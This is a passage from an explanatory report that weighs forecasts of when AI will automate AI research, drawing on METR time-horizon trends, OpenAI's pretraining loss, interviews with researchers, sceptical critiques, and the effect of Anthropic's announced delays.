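Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explained why doubled progress would imply a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins with the fact that progress comes from chips as well as software. If chips grow at the old rate and overall progress doubles, software must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

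speed-up in software progress = (speed-up in labour)^(1/2)

Labour must therefore be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raised this estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic had informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

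The figure of 10 depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If the exponent were only one third, the first step would give 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its progress would take staff 40 times as productive, while Redwood Research guessed 5 times. The match with the staff's reports is therefore weak confirmation, because other reasonable exponents would not have produced it.

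*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other revised forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were overreacting to one report after ignoring months of similar statements from the companies.

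These revisions should count as one piece of evidence, because most of them respond to the same assessment. They also refer to different events:

| Event | Forecaster | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher, under supervision | OpenAI (a target) | March 2028 |
| AI that could build its successor alone | Clark | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027 |
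| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | Under 50% in 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Patel | By 2030 |

Clark's date and the AI Futures Project's are closer than they look, because Clark's probability of at least 60% covers any time before 2029, including 2027.

### What 25 researchers expected

People who publish forecasts may not represent their field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and staff at nonprofits and the leading companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

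They agreed much less about timing. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher thought people could use METR's trend to "put it on a calendar", and estimated that AI was perhaps five doublings away from handling 40-hour tasks. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove groundbreaking.

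Each group also had an explanation for the other's views. Researchers at the companies had watched confident objections fail year after year. Academics remembered decades of broken promises in AI, and some interviewees pointed out that companies have investors to impress. It is unclear from the interviews who was right. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit.

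Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Of the 20 who clearly said what companies would do with models able to do AI research, only half expected them to stay internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was to avoid helping competitors, and the most common for release was the need for revenue. If the majority is right, the public could learn of an automated researcher months after it starts work, and forecasts that rely on released models would predict its arrival too late.

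The sample favours people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The results are therefore useful for understanding people's reasons, but can't show what share of AI researchers would agree. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

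### Longer and longer tasks

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

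Later models exceeded that trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the available tasks.

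If the horizon H doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. Models would reach it around May 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and around April 2028 if it doubled every seven. Uncertainty about the starting horizon matters as much. With doublings every four months, a true starting horizon of 66 hours would bring the date forward to mid-2026, while 5.3 hours would delay it to October 2027.

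The measurements have other weaknesses. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated how long the rest would take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth required little improvement in the models, so a trend fitted to those years may be too steep. Current models are well past that range, and beyond it difficulty rises steadily with the time people need.

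Some forecasters expected the growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning. Its median forecast was still three years until AI with general human ability. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier forecast from METR's work on the task set, gave the end of 2028 as its median date for the automation of AI research.

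METR extended the test in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived. Models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. An AI that runs its own research would have to do this kind of work well.

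### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A second line of evidence comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. For N tokens of unseen text, its loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions lower the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's own code, and said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

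In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

AI may have caused some of this, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI applied a backlog of ideas all at once, together with computing power it had not been able to use. gw (2026), an anonymous reader, pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, just after the break in the trend, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, had described as the result of two years of research. If the backlog explains the break, the loss should soon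 return to a slower decline. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, this explanation will be much less convincing.

General measures of ability do not show the same break. Researchers at METR have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, two models might predict text equally well but gain different amounts from thinking longer.

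*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that research ability is growing seven times as fast, and it can't be used to predict when an automated researcher will appear.

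### The case for later dates

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that short-timeline forecasts rely on tests that are much tidier than real work. He compared METR-style estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At the start of September, the best models were estimated to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

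Critics told Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. The 80% standard is also strict. OpenAI's agents could handle tasks of two to four hours in October if they only had to succeed about half the time. But a company that wants to replace its research staff needs high reliability, so Naam's comparison is a serious objection to dates based on task length alone. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which relies mainly on how fast models' scores have risen.

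Google's experience partly supports the sceptics. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to The News International, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

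The faster trend may also have a cause that isn't self-reinforcing, as the earlier acceleration from reasoning models did. Epoch AI found that those models brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models.

Even people who expect short timelines admit that the feedback is hard to predict. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that a shortage of computing power might stop self-improvement, or that progress might "go vertical". The estimates of returns to research are consistent with both outcomes.

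### Records and interests

People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts than those who expected slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months took between 6 and 18 months.

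By that rule, OpenAI's automated researcher, due 15 months after December 2026, would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030. Todd derived the rule from shorter forecasts in one unusually fast period, but it is still a reasonable way to discount a company's target without dismissing it.

Todd's record is mixed too, since he admits that his 2025 forecasts were too slow. Cotra's forecasts in January 2026 were also too slow, while *AI 2027* predicted faster measurable progress than occurred. None of these forecasters has a long record on the automation of research, because it hasn't happened yet.

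The forecasters' interests also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and Clark owes his position to Anthropic. He called his conclusion reluctant and based it mainly on public information, so others can check it. The AI Futures Project campaigns to slow AI down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. METR depends on the companies for access. A sceptic can also gain readers by contradicting a popular chart. Judging forecasts by how much of their evidence is public is more useful than comparing these interests, and by that standard the forecasts based on Anthropic's redacted data are the hardest to assess.

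### How delays change the dates

The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, and one company has begun to slow its own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

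That is about 6% of the six weeks. Delaying one training run at one company matters little if other work continues. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use what it learns in the delayed run, and its competitors have not made a similar delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, they would do in 14 days what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay research by about 2.3 days. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the delay would be seven days.

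A pause across the whole industry could delay the dates much further, especially if it covered research as well as large training runs. But companies might make up some of the lost time if they kept buying chips during the pause. If their computing power kept growing at the global rate of 3.3-fold a year, they could restart after six months with about 1.8 times as much. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries. If governments adopted such a plan, the date would depend more on how well they enforced it than on any of the trends above.
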